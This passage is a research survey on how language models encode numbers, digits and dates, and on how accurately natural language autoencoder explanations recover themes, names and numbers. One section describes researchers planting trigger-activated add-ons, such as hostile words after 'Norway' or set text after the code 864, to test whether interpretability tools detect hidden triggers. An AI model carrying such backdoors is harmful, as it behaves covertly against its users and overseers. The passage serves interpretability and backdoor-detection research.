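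Gemma, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5 give every digit its own token, so "1519" takes four positions. Llama 3 has a token for each number from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so "1519" becomes "151" and "9". Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe single tokens up to 999 as the common choice in modern models, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples. Some older models have single tokens only up to an arbitrary number, which is 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia-6.9B, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

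The activation at "151" can't depend on the "9" that follows. A reader given this activation could infer that the number begins with 151, and perhaps from the context that it is a year in the 1510s, but would have to guess the last digit. In Gemma, the activation at the "5" doesn't even determine the decade.

Whether a question about a number can be answered from one activation depends on how the model tokenizes the number. Of the two models with public NLAs, Llama-3.3-70B represents 491 as one token and Gemma-3-27B splits it into three. In Gemma, the activation at the first token can hold the "4", but the only information it can hold about the other digits is what the model can predict from the context.

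The activation at a number's last token can hold the whole number, but attention has to carry the earlier digits to that token. Around this point in a name, linear probes can no longer recover the name's fragments. Whether a number's digits survive depends on how the model encodes them.

### Magnitude on a line

The simplest possible code puts numbers on a line. The activation for a number x would then be roughly

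h(x) = x · w + c

where w is a fixed direction in the residual stream and c is everything else in the vector. A linear probe could recover x directly.

GPT-J's representation of numbers looks partly linear. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the direction in which the model's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 vary most, and a number's position along that direction changes roughly linearly with its value. When they included three-digit numbers, they found a sharp jump at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

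But a line doesn't seem precise enough to recover exact numbers. Levy and Geva cite earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, whose linear probes predicted values that correlated strongly with the true numbers but were rarely exactly right. The usual score for such probes, R², makes this easy to miss. It has the same form as the FVE, but measures errors in the predicted number. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 999, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of about 29. If they range only from 3 to 15, the typical error is about 0.4, so rounding will usually give the right number.

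The scale could also be logarithmic, so that distance depends on the ratio between two numbers. In that case 491 and 492 would be over a hundred times closer together than 4 and 5, and large numbers would be even harder to recover exactly. The experiments below don't test for a logarithmic scale.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva suspected from models' arithmetic errors that they don't rely on a number line. If the correct answer to a sum is 833, a model that stored it as a slightly inaccurate position on a line would write something like 831 or 834, but Llama 3 8B is more likely to write 633 or 823. When Levy and Geva gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums.

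When asked which of two numbers was larger, Llama 3 8B was wrong in 8% of cases when the numbers differed only in the hundreds digit, 3% when they differed only in the tens digit and 6% when they differed only in the units digit. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should be by far the easiest, because they are the farthest apart.

These errors suggest that the model stores the digits separately. Levy and Geva tested this with circular probes, which place each digit t on a circle:

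circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. 0 is at 0 degrees, 1 at 36 degrees and 9 at 324 degrees, which puts 9 next to 0 again. For each digit place, they trained a matrix P that turns an activation h into a point on a plane, minimising the average of

‖P h − circle(t)‖²

To read out the digit, one takes the angle of the point P h, divides it by 36 degrees and rounds.

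The prompts were the numbers up to 2,000, each on its own, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. The probes received the activation at the last token. Averaged over layers 3 and up, they got all the digits right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In the best layers, they reached 96% and 100%. A probe that treated the whole number as one of 2,000 points on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time on average. Probes for other bases did much worse than those for base 10. The best, base 5, reached 67% and 72%, perhaps because 5 divides 10, so a number's last digits in base 5 depend only on its last decimal digits.

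About half of the test numbers would have had four digits, and neither model has a single token for those. Even if all the failures were four-digit numbers, the probes would still have recovered about four-fifths of the four-digit numbers from the last token. Digits therefore seem to remain recoverable after the step at which the fragments of names are lost, though the two results come from different kinds of probe. A prompt that contains only a number is also an easy case, because in an ordinary passage the same vector has to hold information about everything else too.

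The digit code also appears when numbers are written as words. Levy and Geva's probes, which had no training on words, correctly identified up to 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty".

To find out whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the part of the activation that a probe reads. This moves a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 modulo 10, so flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar edit based on a linear code succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the output, but the model probably has other ways to retrieve the number, or has already copied some of the information elsewhere by layer 3.

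They suggest that models store digits separately because this protects against noise. If a model represented numbers as points on a line, a 1% error would turn 120 into about 121. If it represents each digit as an angle on a circle, the angle has to shift by more than 18 degrees before the nearest digit changes, so rounding to the nearest digit removes smaller errors.

### A helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine a line with several circles. In their account, the activation for a number a is

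h(a) = C · B(a)

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, plus the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With just one period, the numbers would form a helix, moving along a line while turning in a circle.

For 491, the pair with period 10 completes 49.1 turns. Whole turns don't change the angle, so the remaining 0.1 of a turn gives 36 degrees. The pair with period 100 completes 4.91 turns, and the remaining 0.91 of a turn gives 327.6 degrees. The pair with period 2 gives 180 degrees, as it does for every odd number, and the pair with period 5 gives 72 degrees.

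The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out clearly when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed GPT-J's activations for the numbers up to 360. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They then fitted the helix to the numbers 0 to 99 and tested it with activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose:

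| Replacement for the activation at the first number | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix with nine terms | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| General-purpose compression to nine dimensions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation, and the circles account for nearly all of what it recovers. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the general-purpose compression. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain structure that a helix does not capture.

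Circles also let a model add two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 3 is at 108 degrees and 8 is at 288 degrees. These add up to 396 degrees, which is the same as 36 degrees, the position of 1, the last digit of 11. GPT-J first copies the codes for both numbers to the last token of the prompt, and the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate exactly how these layers combine the angles, and their evidence for the method is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

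### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The two codes are easiest to compare on a number and two near misses:

| Part of the code | 491 | 492 | 591 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit circle, hundreds | 144° | 144° | 180° |
| Digit circle, tens | 324° | 324° | 324° |
| Digit circle, units | 36° | 72° | 36° |
| Helix, period 100 | 327.6° | 331.2° | 327.6° |
| Helix, period 10 | 36° | 72° | 36° |
| Helix, period 5 | 72° | 144° | 72° |
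| Helix, period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Helix, line | 491 | 492 | 591 |

The digit-circle and helix accounts use the same circle for the units digit and differ only slightly for the tens. The tens digit's circle stays at 324 degrees from 490 to 499, while the helix's period-100 angle keeps turning by 3.6 degrees per number. Both accounts can also explain why so many errors are multiples of 10. In the helix, a 36-degree error in the period-100 angle changes the number by 10, while the shorter periods still give the right last digit.

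The two accounts conflict on the hundreds digit. In the helix, 491 and 591 have the same angles and differ only along the line, whereas Levy and Geva find a separate circle for the hundreds digit. The accounts probably differ because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix only to numbers below 100, which have no hundreds digit. The probes' high accuracy on longer numbers suggests that a helix for those numbers would need at least one more period. The models could also store a number in several ways at once, as both papers acknowledge.

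If a model represents each digit on a separate circle, 491 is about as close to 591 as it is to 492. A reader that gets one digit wrong could then be off by 100 as easily as by 1, so a description with a large numerical error may still have some of the digits right.

### Years and dates

A year can be in an activation without being in the text, because the model associates it with a name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the Llama-2 models the names of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They trained linear probes to predict the year of death from the activation at the last token of the name. They did the same for the release years of songs, films and books and for the publication dates of newspaper headlines:

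| R² of the linear probe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release year, 1950–2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headline date, 2010–2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

An R² of 0.785 still allows large errors because the years of death cover such a long period. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B and found a median error of 95 years. Nearly all the variation in the data is between centuries, so a probe can get a high R² just by predicting roughly the right century. Within a century, the correlation between the predicted and true years was only 0.12. Such a probe might place Dante, who died in 1321, somewhere in the late Middle Ages, but it would give almost no information about the last two digits of the year.

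Much of this information may come from which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz ran the same test on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Its median error was 175 years. Another method, which learns a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, did about as well as Llama-2-7B on the people it covers, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82. This method has an advantage because each vector is tied to a specific article, which removes any ambiguity about which person a name refers to. Barenholtz concludes only that probes like these can't show that language models represent time, not that the models have no such representation.

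Both studies used probes that predict a single value, and such probes also fail to recover exact whole numbers. A circular probe for each digit of the year might do better. The activation at a name also doesn't have to hold the year digit by digit, because the model can work out the digits at later tokens if someone asks for the year. Still, *Concept Incongruence* (2025) also reports that Llama has no reliable representation of the year of death. In role-play experiments, its probes could not reliably separate the years when a character was alive from the years after the character's death.

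The model seems to use its rough representation of time. In Llama-2-7B, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release years of songs, films and books. When they fixed this neuron at different values, the model changed its prediction for the decade digit, the next token after prompts stating that a work "was written in 19".

Models also seem to represent months and weekdays on separate circles, according to work by Engels and colleagues (2024) that Levy and Geva cite. If the months are evenly spaced, they are 30 degrees apart, with December next to January. A date like November 15, 1519 would then combine a position on the circle of months with the digits of two numbers. It's unclear how a model keeps these parts together, or whether a reader that gets the month right is more likely to get the day right.

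### Correct answers behind wrong outputs

An activation can also hold numbers that the model has computed. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems such as "327+471=" and took the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so they concentrated on the first digit of the result, where the model also makes most of its errors.

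They compared four kinds of probe. The linear probe computes

ŷ = w · h + b

and rounds the result to the nearest digit. The circular probe computes two weighted sums of the activation and turns them into an angle:

θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), ŷ = 10θ / 2π

Here atan2 gives the angle of the point whose coordinates are the two sums. The other two probes were logistic regression, which computes a separate score for each of the ten digits, and a small neural network. The linear probe did poorly in every layer. The other three improved with depth and reached about 92% in the last few layers.

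The linear probe fails because it has to put all ten digits in order along one direction, which is impossible if they lie on a circle, where 0 is next to 9. Logistic regression also uses only weighted sums, and it worked about as well as the neural network, so the linear probe's failure doesn't mean that the digit is hard to extract.

Sun and colleagues then trained the probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum instead of the model's own answer, and accuracy was again above 90%. The model got half of the additions wrong, so a probe that had only found the model's answer would have been right about half the time. The activation evidently contains information about both the correct sum and the model's answer, even when they differ.

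The probes might have done the addition themselves, since the activation could also contain the two numbers being added. Sun and colleagues tested this by training neural-network probes to extract these numbers at layer 5. These probes recovered the individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct sum only worked well in much deeper layers. If the probes were doing the addition, the sum probes should have worked well at layer 5 too. Sun and colleagues think it most likely that the deeper layers hold partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probes clean up.

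One can tell whether the model is about to make a mistake by comparing the two predicted digits. Most of Sun and colleagues' error detectors were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on plain additions also worked on the steps of written word problems, with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that a detector flagged, it corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps without making any correct ones wrong.

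This makes readers harder to evaluate. If a description of the activation at the equals sign gives a different number from the one the model then writes, the description isn't necessarily wrong, because it may have recovered the correct sum.

### Numbers that the model holds but doesn't use

A probe can also find a number that looks like a step in the model's calculation but has no effect on the result. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small ten-layer models on a task with a known formula. The model receives a number N, a base B and a position D, and has to give the digit at that position when N is written in that base:

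y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 491, B = 10 and D = 1, the formula divides 491 by 10 to get 49.1, rounds down to 49 and takes the remainder after dividing by 10, which is 9, the tens digit. The three models that Darade and Thorat trained got 99.83% of the answers right on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

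Linear probes recovered every step of the formula. At the token for D, they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 and N / B^D with an R² of 0.96. At the tokens where the model writes the answer, they recovered the answer with an R² of 0.94. These results alone would suggest that the model computes N / B^D at the token for D and passes it to later tokens.

Darade and Thorat tested this by replacing what the output tokens receive from the token for D with the corresponding input from another prompt, while keeping the rest of the calculation the same. If this input carried the quotient N / B^D, the answer should change whenever the other prompt had a different N, B or D. When only N or only B was different, the answer never changed. When only D was different, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output tokens therefore use the token for D to determine which position to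 report, and do not use the quotient that the probes found there.

The probes could also recover some of these quantities from the activations of untrained models with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training, so some of their success must come from the design of the network and the task. Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the model calculates the answer at the output tokens, where it could still carry out the steps of the formula. Their models are also tiny and do only one task, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a large language model.

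Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, reports a similar gap in ordinary language models. He asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that repeated the word ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered 10. Linear probes could still recover the correct count from the models that answered incorrectly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' R² was above 0.99 from the first layer on.

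Venkatesh traces the wrong answer to a late layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gives 12 as the top number just before the feed-forward part of layer 14, and 8 just after it. He concludes that this part of the network overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer.

The evidence for this is mixed. The logit lens gives 12 before that step for lists of 8 to 15 apples, so the number that layer 14 replaces isn't the correct count. When Venkatesh deleted the layer's feed-forward output, the model still answered 8 for ten apples and was wrong for every other length he tested. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3.2-3B. When he replaced the feed-forward output of layer 26 with its average over lists of different words, the answer for ten apples changed from 14 to 11. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces made this model answer 10.

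The probes may also have measured something other than the count. Venkatesh trained them on just 13 prompts, which differed only in how many times they repeated a word. Each additional apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe at the last token could get the count right from that token's position alone. A reader that outputs "ten apples" could do the same. Its output would be correct about the text, but wouldn't show that the model had counted the apples or help anyone predict that the model was about to answer 8.

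## How often explanations get themes, names and numbers right

For ordinary passages, accuracy results depend heavily on what researchers count as correct. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. One judge saw only the NLA's explanation, which is the description that the verbalizer writes, and had to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Another judge compared the claims in the explanations with the text, and found that the text contradicted or didn't support at least 76.3% of them.

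### What counts as right

The strictest method is exact match, in which a program searches the output for a particular string, such as "1519", so nobody has to judge what the output means. The result still depends on the matching rule. De Schamphelaere and colleagues count only whole words, and count a code only if no other digit touches it, so "1864" doesn't count as "864". Such a rule can be too strict. In one of their tests, a passage mentioning an "Indonesian province" didn't count as naming Indonesia.

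Exact match can also be too lenient, because some words in a long output will match by accident. The test with Indonesia used factual questions that depend on something they don't name, such as a question about the capital of the largest island nation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored eight passages per question. When the passages came from a search of web text for similar activations, they contained the missing name for 31.5% of the questions. The figure fell to 12.0% when the researchers had a language model judge whether the passages named the missing thing, and subtracted the rate at which it accepted a name from a different question.

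Giving partial credit for each correct digit is no better, because it can favor the less accurate number. If the text has 1519, "1919" gets three digits right and "1520" only two, even though "1520" is off by one year and "1919" by 400.

Scoring by source support covers the whole explanation instead of one string. A judge, usually another language model, splits the explanation into separate claims and checks each one against the source text. A claim that the text contradicts or doesn't support is called a confabulation, even if it is true. For example, if a passage names an actor and the explanation adds his correct birthday, the birthday counts as unsupported unless the passage also gives it.

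In a multiple-choice test, the judge sees the explanation but not the text, and answers a question. This measures how much someone could learn from the explanation, but the result depends on how similar the options are and can also depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested readers that answer questions directly, simple rewordings changed their scores by up to ten percentage points.

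In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text is "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B correctly described the end of the text as a clause about someone's actual name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

The explanation doesn't contain "Grizzell", so it fails on exact match. It also fails on source support, because the judge flagged the invented names as contradicting the text. But it would easily pass a multiple-choice question about the topic, with options such as a person's real name, a football result and a recipe. It might even pass a question about the surname, because a judge choosing between Grizzell and Thompson could well pick Grizzell, which looks more like "Ellzell".

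The resemblance may arise because the activation holds the last fragment of a rare name but not the whole name. Lek and colleagues take the activation at the last token of the text, which is probably the final fragment of "Grizzell", and all three invented surnames contain "ell". A single example can't establish this, though, and none of the three scoring methods would detect it.

Exact match measures whether a given true item appears somewhere in the explanation, while source support measures what share of the explanation is true. An explanation that lists twenty possible years, only one of them correct, scores well on exact match but poorly on source support.

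An NLA can often name the right thing and still get most of its claims wrong. In the test with unstated names, the NLA for Qwen3.6-27B named the missing thing in at least one of eight explanations for 81.5% of the questions. For the question about the largest island nation, however, none of the eight named Indonesia, and one pointed to Australia or New Zealand. Someone who reads a single explanation without knowing the answer can't tell which of these two kinds of question it comes from.

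### Identifying a text without describing it

A high multiple-choice score can come entirely from thematic content. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses Chalnev's version of the NLA, whose explanations can be matched to the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training cycle works, not as proof that the descriptions are good. Linear probes also classified the same activations better than his verbalizer did.

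Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, as much as specifying a three-digit number. An explanation can supply those bits without getting any name or number right, because ten independent yes/no properties are enough to tell 1,024 texts apart. Examples are whether a text is in English, whether it is fiction and whether it is about medicine. The score would be much stronger evidence that explanations carry numbers if all 1,000 candidates were the same passage with a different number in each.

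### Anthropic's analysis of claims by level

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the source text supported an explanation's claims, separately for each level of specificity. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text similar to a language model's training data. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then extracted the claims that could be checked against the text, judged whether each was correct, and sorted them by specificity.

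They illustrate the levels with a passage about Korean historical records:

- A claim about the theme is that the content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty.
- A claim about an entity is that the text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong.
- A claim about a detail is, for example, that the text contains a particular quotation.

The text supported thematic claims more often than specific ones. According to a second-hand account of the results, it supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. If these figures are right, claims about entities were only slightly more reliable than claims about details, and more than a third of thematic claims were unsupported.

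False claims are usually still related to the text. For the Korean passage, the NLA's explanation included the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. The title isn't in the passage, but a text about the dynasty's records could easily have cited it. An invented quotation can be just as plausible. In another of the study's examples, Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation correctly described the text as playful verse, but quoted it as "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it". A judge would accept the claim about the genre and reject the quotation, even though the quotation correctly includes the carrot and the grabbing.

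Broad descriptions score higher than details partly because they are easier to get right by chance. "A formal historical narrative" is true of a great many passages, so an NLA could often get this right without having learned much from the activation. Almost no passages mention Jungjong, so a correct name is much stronger evidence that the information came from the activation, or at least from something closely tied to it. Getting 24% of details right is far better than guessing, but much too low to rely on any one detail.

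The difference between 28% and 24% is too small to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the judge, Haiku 4.5, as generally reliable but sometimes wrong, and errors especially distort low rates. If 20 of 100 claims at some level are true and the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, for true and false claims alike, it would accept 19 of the true claims and 4 of the 80 false ones, a rate of 23%.

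The analysis also has no separate rate for numbers or dates. A wrong year and a wrong quotation would both lower the figure for details, so readers can't tell from it which error is more common. True claims recur across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones, but the analysis doesn't split this result by type of detail either.

### Four released NLAs

Lek and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in three separate roles, and showed it only what each role required.

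The utility judge received an explanation and a multiple-choice question. In twelve classification tasks, with 112 texts each, it had to identify properties of the source text such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language. For each of 500 documents, it had to choose the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates. For each of 248 conversations, it had to predict whether the target model would answer the user's request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

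The source-support judge received the text and the explanation, and had to quote the text whenever it labelled a claim supported or contradicted. The scores exclude predictions about upcoming text and claims about hidden computation, because neither can be checked against the source text. The writing judge received only the explanation and checked for unclear wording, repetition and conflicting statements. In the Jonn Hart example, it flagged the incompatible names.

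These are the results for the released NLAs, in percent:

| Target model | Classification accuracy | True continuation chosen | Behaviour predicted (F1) | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
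| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both misses and false alarms, here averaged over the three kinds of behavior.

The explanations for Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of confabulated claims, but the judge still found the true continuation among ten from them 98.0% of the time. For example, an explanation with one correct claim about the theme and three invented surnames would have 75% of its claims wrong, but the correct claim may be enough to identify the true continuation if the other nine are about different subjects. The share of wrong claims therefore depends on how many guesses an NLA makes about each point as well as on how much it gets right.

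Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs of their own with the same recipe and found a similar pattern. These NLAs scored 77.5% to 84.2% on classification and 96.0% to 97.6% on continuations, and 77.8% to 83.7% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted.

In Lek and colleagues' tests of the released NLAs, the text supported only 7% to 24% of the claims, which is worse than the rates for Opus 4.6 would suggest. The two studies are hard to compare because they used different target models and judges. The length of the texts may also matter. Lek and colleagues checked claims on the texts from the classification tasks, and the Jonn Hart text is a single sentence. NLAs are trained on much longer texts, so some of the unsupported claims could come from a verbalizer that has learned to describe a page of context and invents what is missing when given only a sentence.

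### What the averages leave out

One of the twelve classification tasks tests whether a specific name appears in the text. The "number" task tests grammatical number (singular or plural) rather than digits. Lek and colleagues report only the average over all twelve tasks, so it's unclear how well the explanations did on either one.

Gemma-3-27B's average across the twelve tasks is 85.7%, but the explanations could still fail completely on exact names. If the task with exact names is a yes/no question and the explanations didn't help at all, the judge would score 50% on it. The other eleven tasks would then need to average only 88.9% to give 85.7% overall.

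A different test by Lek and colleagues gives a better idea of how much specific information the explanations carry. They paired each text with a similar one and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question is who lent the book. The judge then answered it once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of the other text. The score is

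log [ p(correct answer | matching explanation) / p(correct answer | other explanation) ]

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer. An explanation that mentions only a loan of a book scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well.

The NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained had positive scores, so their explanations carried some information beyond the shared topic. Without any explanation, the judge was at chance, or 50%. Late in training, the matching explanation alone raised the log probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 on average, out of a possible 0.69. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 68% to 82% for the correct answer.

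The explanations help with questions that the topic can't settle, but they leave a good deal of doubt. This fits the claim-by-claim results much better than the near-perfect scores for continuations do. The 658 pairs of texts include factual, linguistic and evaluative questions, and Lek and colleagues don't separate out the ones about names or numbers.

### Words and three-digit codes

The most direct comparison between words and digits comes from a test of the MAEM, the model that writes example texts for a given direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 of the small add-ons described earlier, each of which makes the model write a few planted words after its trigger. For 32 of them, the trigger is a common word. One makes the model write "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". For the other 16, the trigger is a three-digit code at the end of a sentence. One makes the model write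 about Sleeping Beauty after a request to authenticate with the code 864.

Each add-on contains a read direction, which detects the trigger, and a write direction, which produces the planted words. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the read direction to the MAEM, had it write 16 texts, cut each to 32 tokens and searched the results for the trigger. They compared this with a corpus search, which picks the 16 passages out of ten million whose activations align most closely with the read direction.

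As mentioned earlier, 69% of the MAEM's texts contained the word triggers and none contained the codes. The corpus search reached 49% for words and 5% for codes. De Schamphelaere and colleagues call the word triggers "thematic", but a text on the same subject counted only if it contained the trigger word itself. The test therefore compares exact recovery of common words with exact recovery of digits.

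Results varied widely between words. For 16 of the 32 words, including "Norway" and "lighthouse", all 16 texts named the trigger, while for four others, such as "satchel" and "sparrow", none did. The MAEM's advantage over corpus search is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers searched all ten million passages for only the first 16 of the 32 words, and the MAEM's rate on those words is 61%.

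Both methods also used whichever sign worked better for each direction. Without this advantage, the MAEM's rate for words is only 35%. That sign can't be known in advance, because flipping an add-on's read and write directions together leaves its behavior unchanged.

### Why a weight direction is a hard test

A read direction is part of an add-on's weights. It isn't an activation that the model produced while reading a text, and this limits what the failure on codes can show. If a is the read direction and x is the activation that the add-on receives, the strength of its response scales with the single number

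a · x

During training, the add-on has to respond to 864 but not to other codes in similar sentences, so it has to ignore everything the sentences have in common.

As a simplified example, suppose an activation at "864" has three parts: 5 units for "instructions about logging in", 3 for "a number" and 1 for "the digits 864". A read direction that gave weight to logging in or to numbers in general would also respond to 865, so the best detector points only along the third part, as (0, 0, 1). This direction detects 864 very well, but its cosine similarity with the full activation (5, 3, 1) is only 1/√35, or about 0.17, and it looks little like any activation the model would produce.

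The real measurements are in the same range. For the codes, the best match in ten million passages had an average cosine of 0.22 with the read direction, and the best of the MAEM's texts averaged 0.19. On 400 ordinary activations, a single MAEM text averaged 0.80 with the mean subtracted. Read directions also don't describe only the trigger. For the word triggers, 20% of the MAEM's texts named one of the planted words, which belong to the write side.

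The test therefore doesn't show that the MAEM would miss 864 in an activation taken at that number in a text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran the MAEM on differences between activations with and without the add-on, but scored the results only for the planted words, not the codes.

The 0% score is also weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from 512 texts, 24% of which contained a number. If each of these roughly 123 texts had one random three-digit number, guessing would get about 0.12 of them right on average, so it would very likely score zero too. Even a reader ten times as accurate as guessing would have about a 30% chance of getting none right. The MAEM could also have recovered the first digit, or the fact that the number was large, and still scored 0%.

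The texts for the codes suggest that the MAEM picked up the general subject, since many of them were about equations, sums and running totals. As with the invented surnames in the Jonn Hart example, the output had the right kind of content but the wrong details. The corpus search found the exact code a little more often, perhaps because it only has to find a passage that already contains the digits rather than generate them.

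The numeric add-ons also contain non-numeric content. Their write directions produce phrases such as "sleeping beauty", and 21% of the MAEM's texts for these directions contained one of the planted phrases, or 31% when texts on the right subject also counted. For the add-ons with word triggers, the rates were 85% and 90%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues treat the planted phrases as ordinary topics, but don't explain why the MAEM recovered them so much less often for the numeric add-ons. Something other than the digits may have made these add-ons harder to read.

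### Digits and dates scored separately

Few published tests score digits or dates on their own. Apart from the codes, the closest is another experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, which used components from a sparse autoencoder. They gave the MAEM the direction of each component and counted it as a failure if none of eight texts made the component respond. They then grouped the components by the kind of text that normally makes them respond:

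| What the component responds to | Number of components | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 191 | 1.6% |
| Words | 818 | 4.5% |
| Entities | 120 | 14.2% |
| Lists and tables | 103 | 25.2% |
| Numbers | 55 | 27.3% |
| Copies of earlier text | 32 | 34.4% |
| Templates | 167 | 37.7% |

Topics are again the easiest, names are harder, and numbers are the hardest. But a text can make a number component respond without containing the right number, so this tests whether the MAEM can write text with suitable numbers, not whether it gets the digits right.

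The difficulty may also have less to do with digits than with their surroundings. Components that respond most strongly at a digit, a punctuation mark or a space fail about as often as the rest (10.6% compared with 11.7%). Failures are concentrated among components that depend on position in a larger structure, such as a formatted number or a table row. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that the direction alone doesn't convey this structure. If so, a number in running prose might be easier to recover than the same number in a table or an identification code.

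Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a much broader set of tests on NLAs for Qwen3-8B. They measure how many claims about the text are accurate, but report a single figure for all claims. Their closest test of dates uses excerpts from books written between 1700 and 1920. Qwen3-8B has to assign each excerpt to one of three eras, using either the text itself or explanations of four to eight activations from it. It was usually more accurate with the explanations. This helps show what the model can infer from style, but an explanation can point to the right era and still give the wrong year, since each era covers decades.

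In their mathematics test, Qwen3-8B has to answer a problem immediately with just a number, and the NLA explains the activation at the token before the answer. A judge then looks for a plausible method in the explanation, such as the use of Vieta's formula. This test doesn't score digits either, so an explanation can pass without containing any correct number.

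## Where exact words do come through

Explanations are much more reliable on certain single words than on names, quotations and dates in general. They usually name the token at the position being read and often suggest the token that comes next. They can also name a word the model has ready but hasn't written, such as a planned rhyme or a secret it was trained to keep. When that word appears nowhere in the text, the explanation can't have come from copying the text.

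### The latest token

The last paragraph of an explanation from the open-model NLAs usually describes the current token, as Claude's warm-start summaries did. One explanation for Gemma-3-12B ends with a note that the final token is the word "problematic" and that a noun such as "elements" or "aspects" should follow.

This paragraph of the explanation usually quotes the token correctly, even when the rest is wrong. In one experiment, researchers warm-started an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries. Almost all of its claims were still false after training, but in a published example it named the final token correctly. The false summaries had nearly always quoted the last words correctly, so the NLA had learned to do this from true examples. An NLA trained to quote the last 64 tokens also tended to get the last one right but most of the others wrong. These are individual examples,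 though, and there doesn't seem to be a published success rate for the current token.

The current token should be easy to recover, since attention doesn't have to bring it in from elsewhere. (Token erasure is a partial exception, since linear probes also lose the current token at the end of a multi-token word.)

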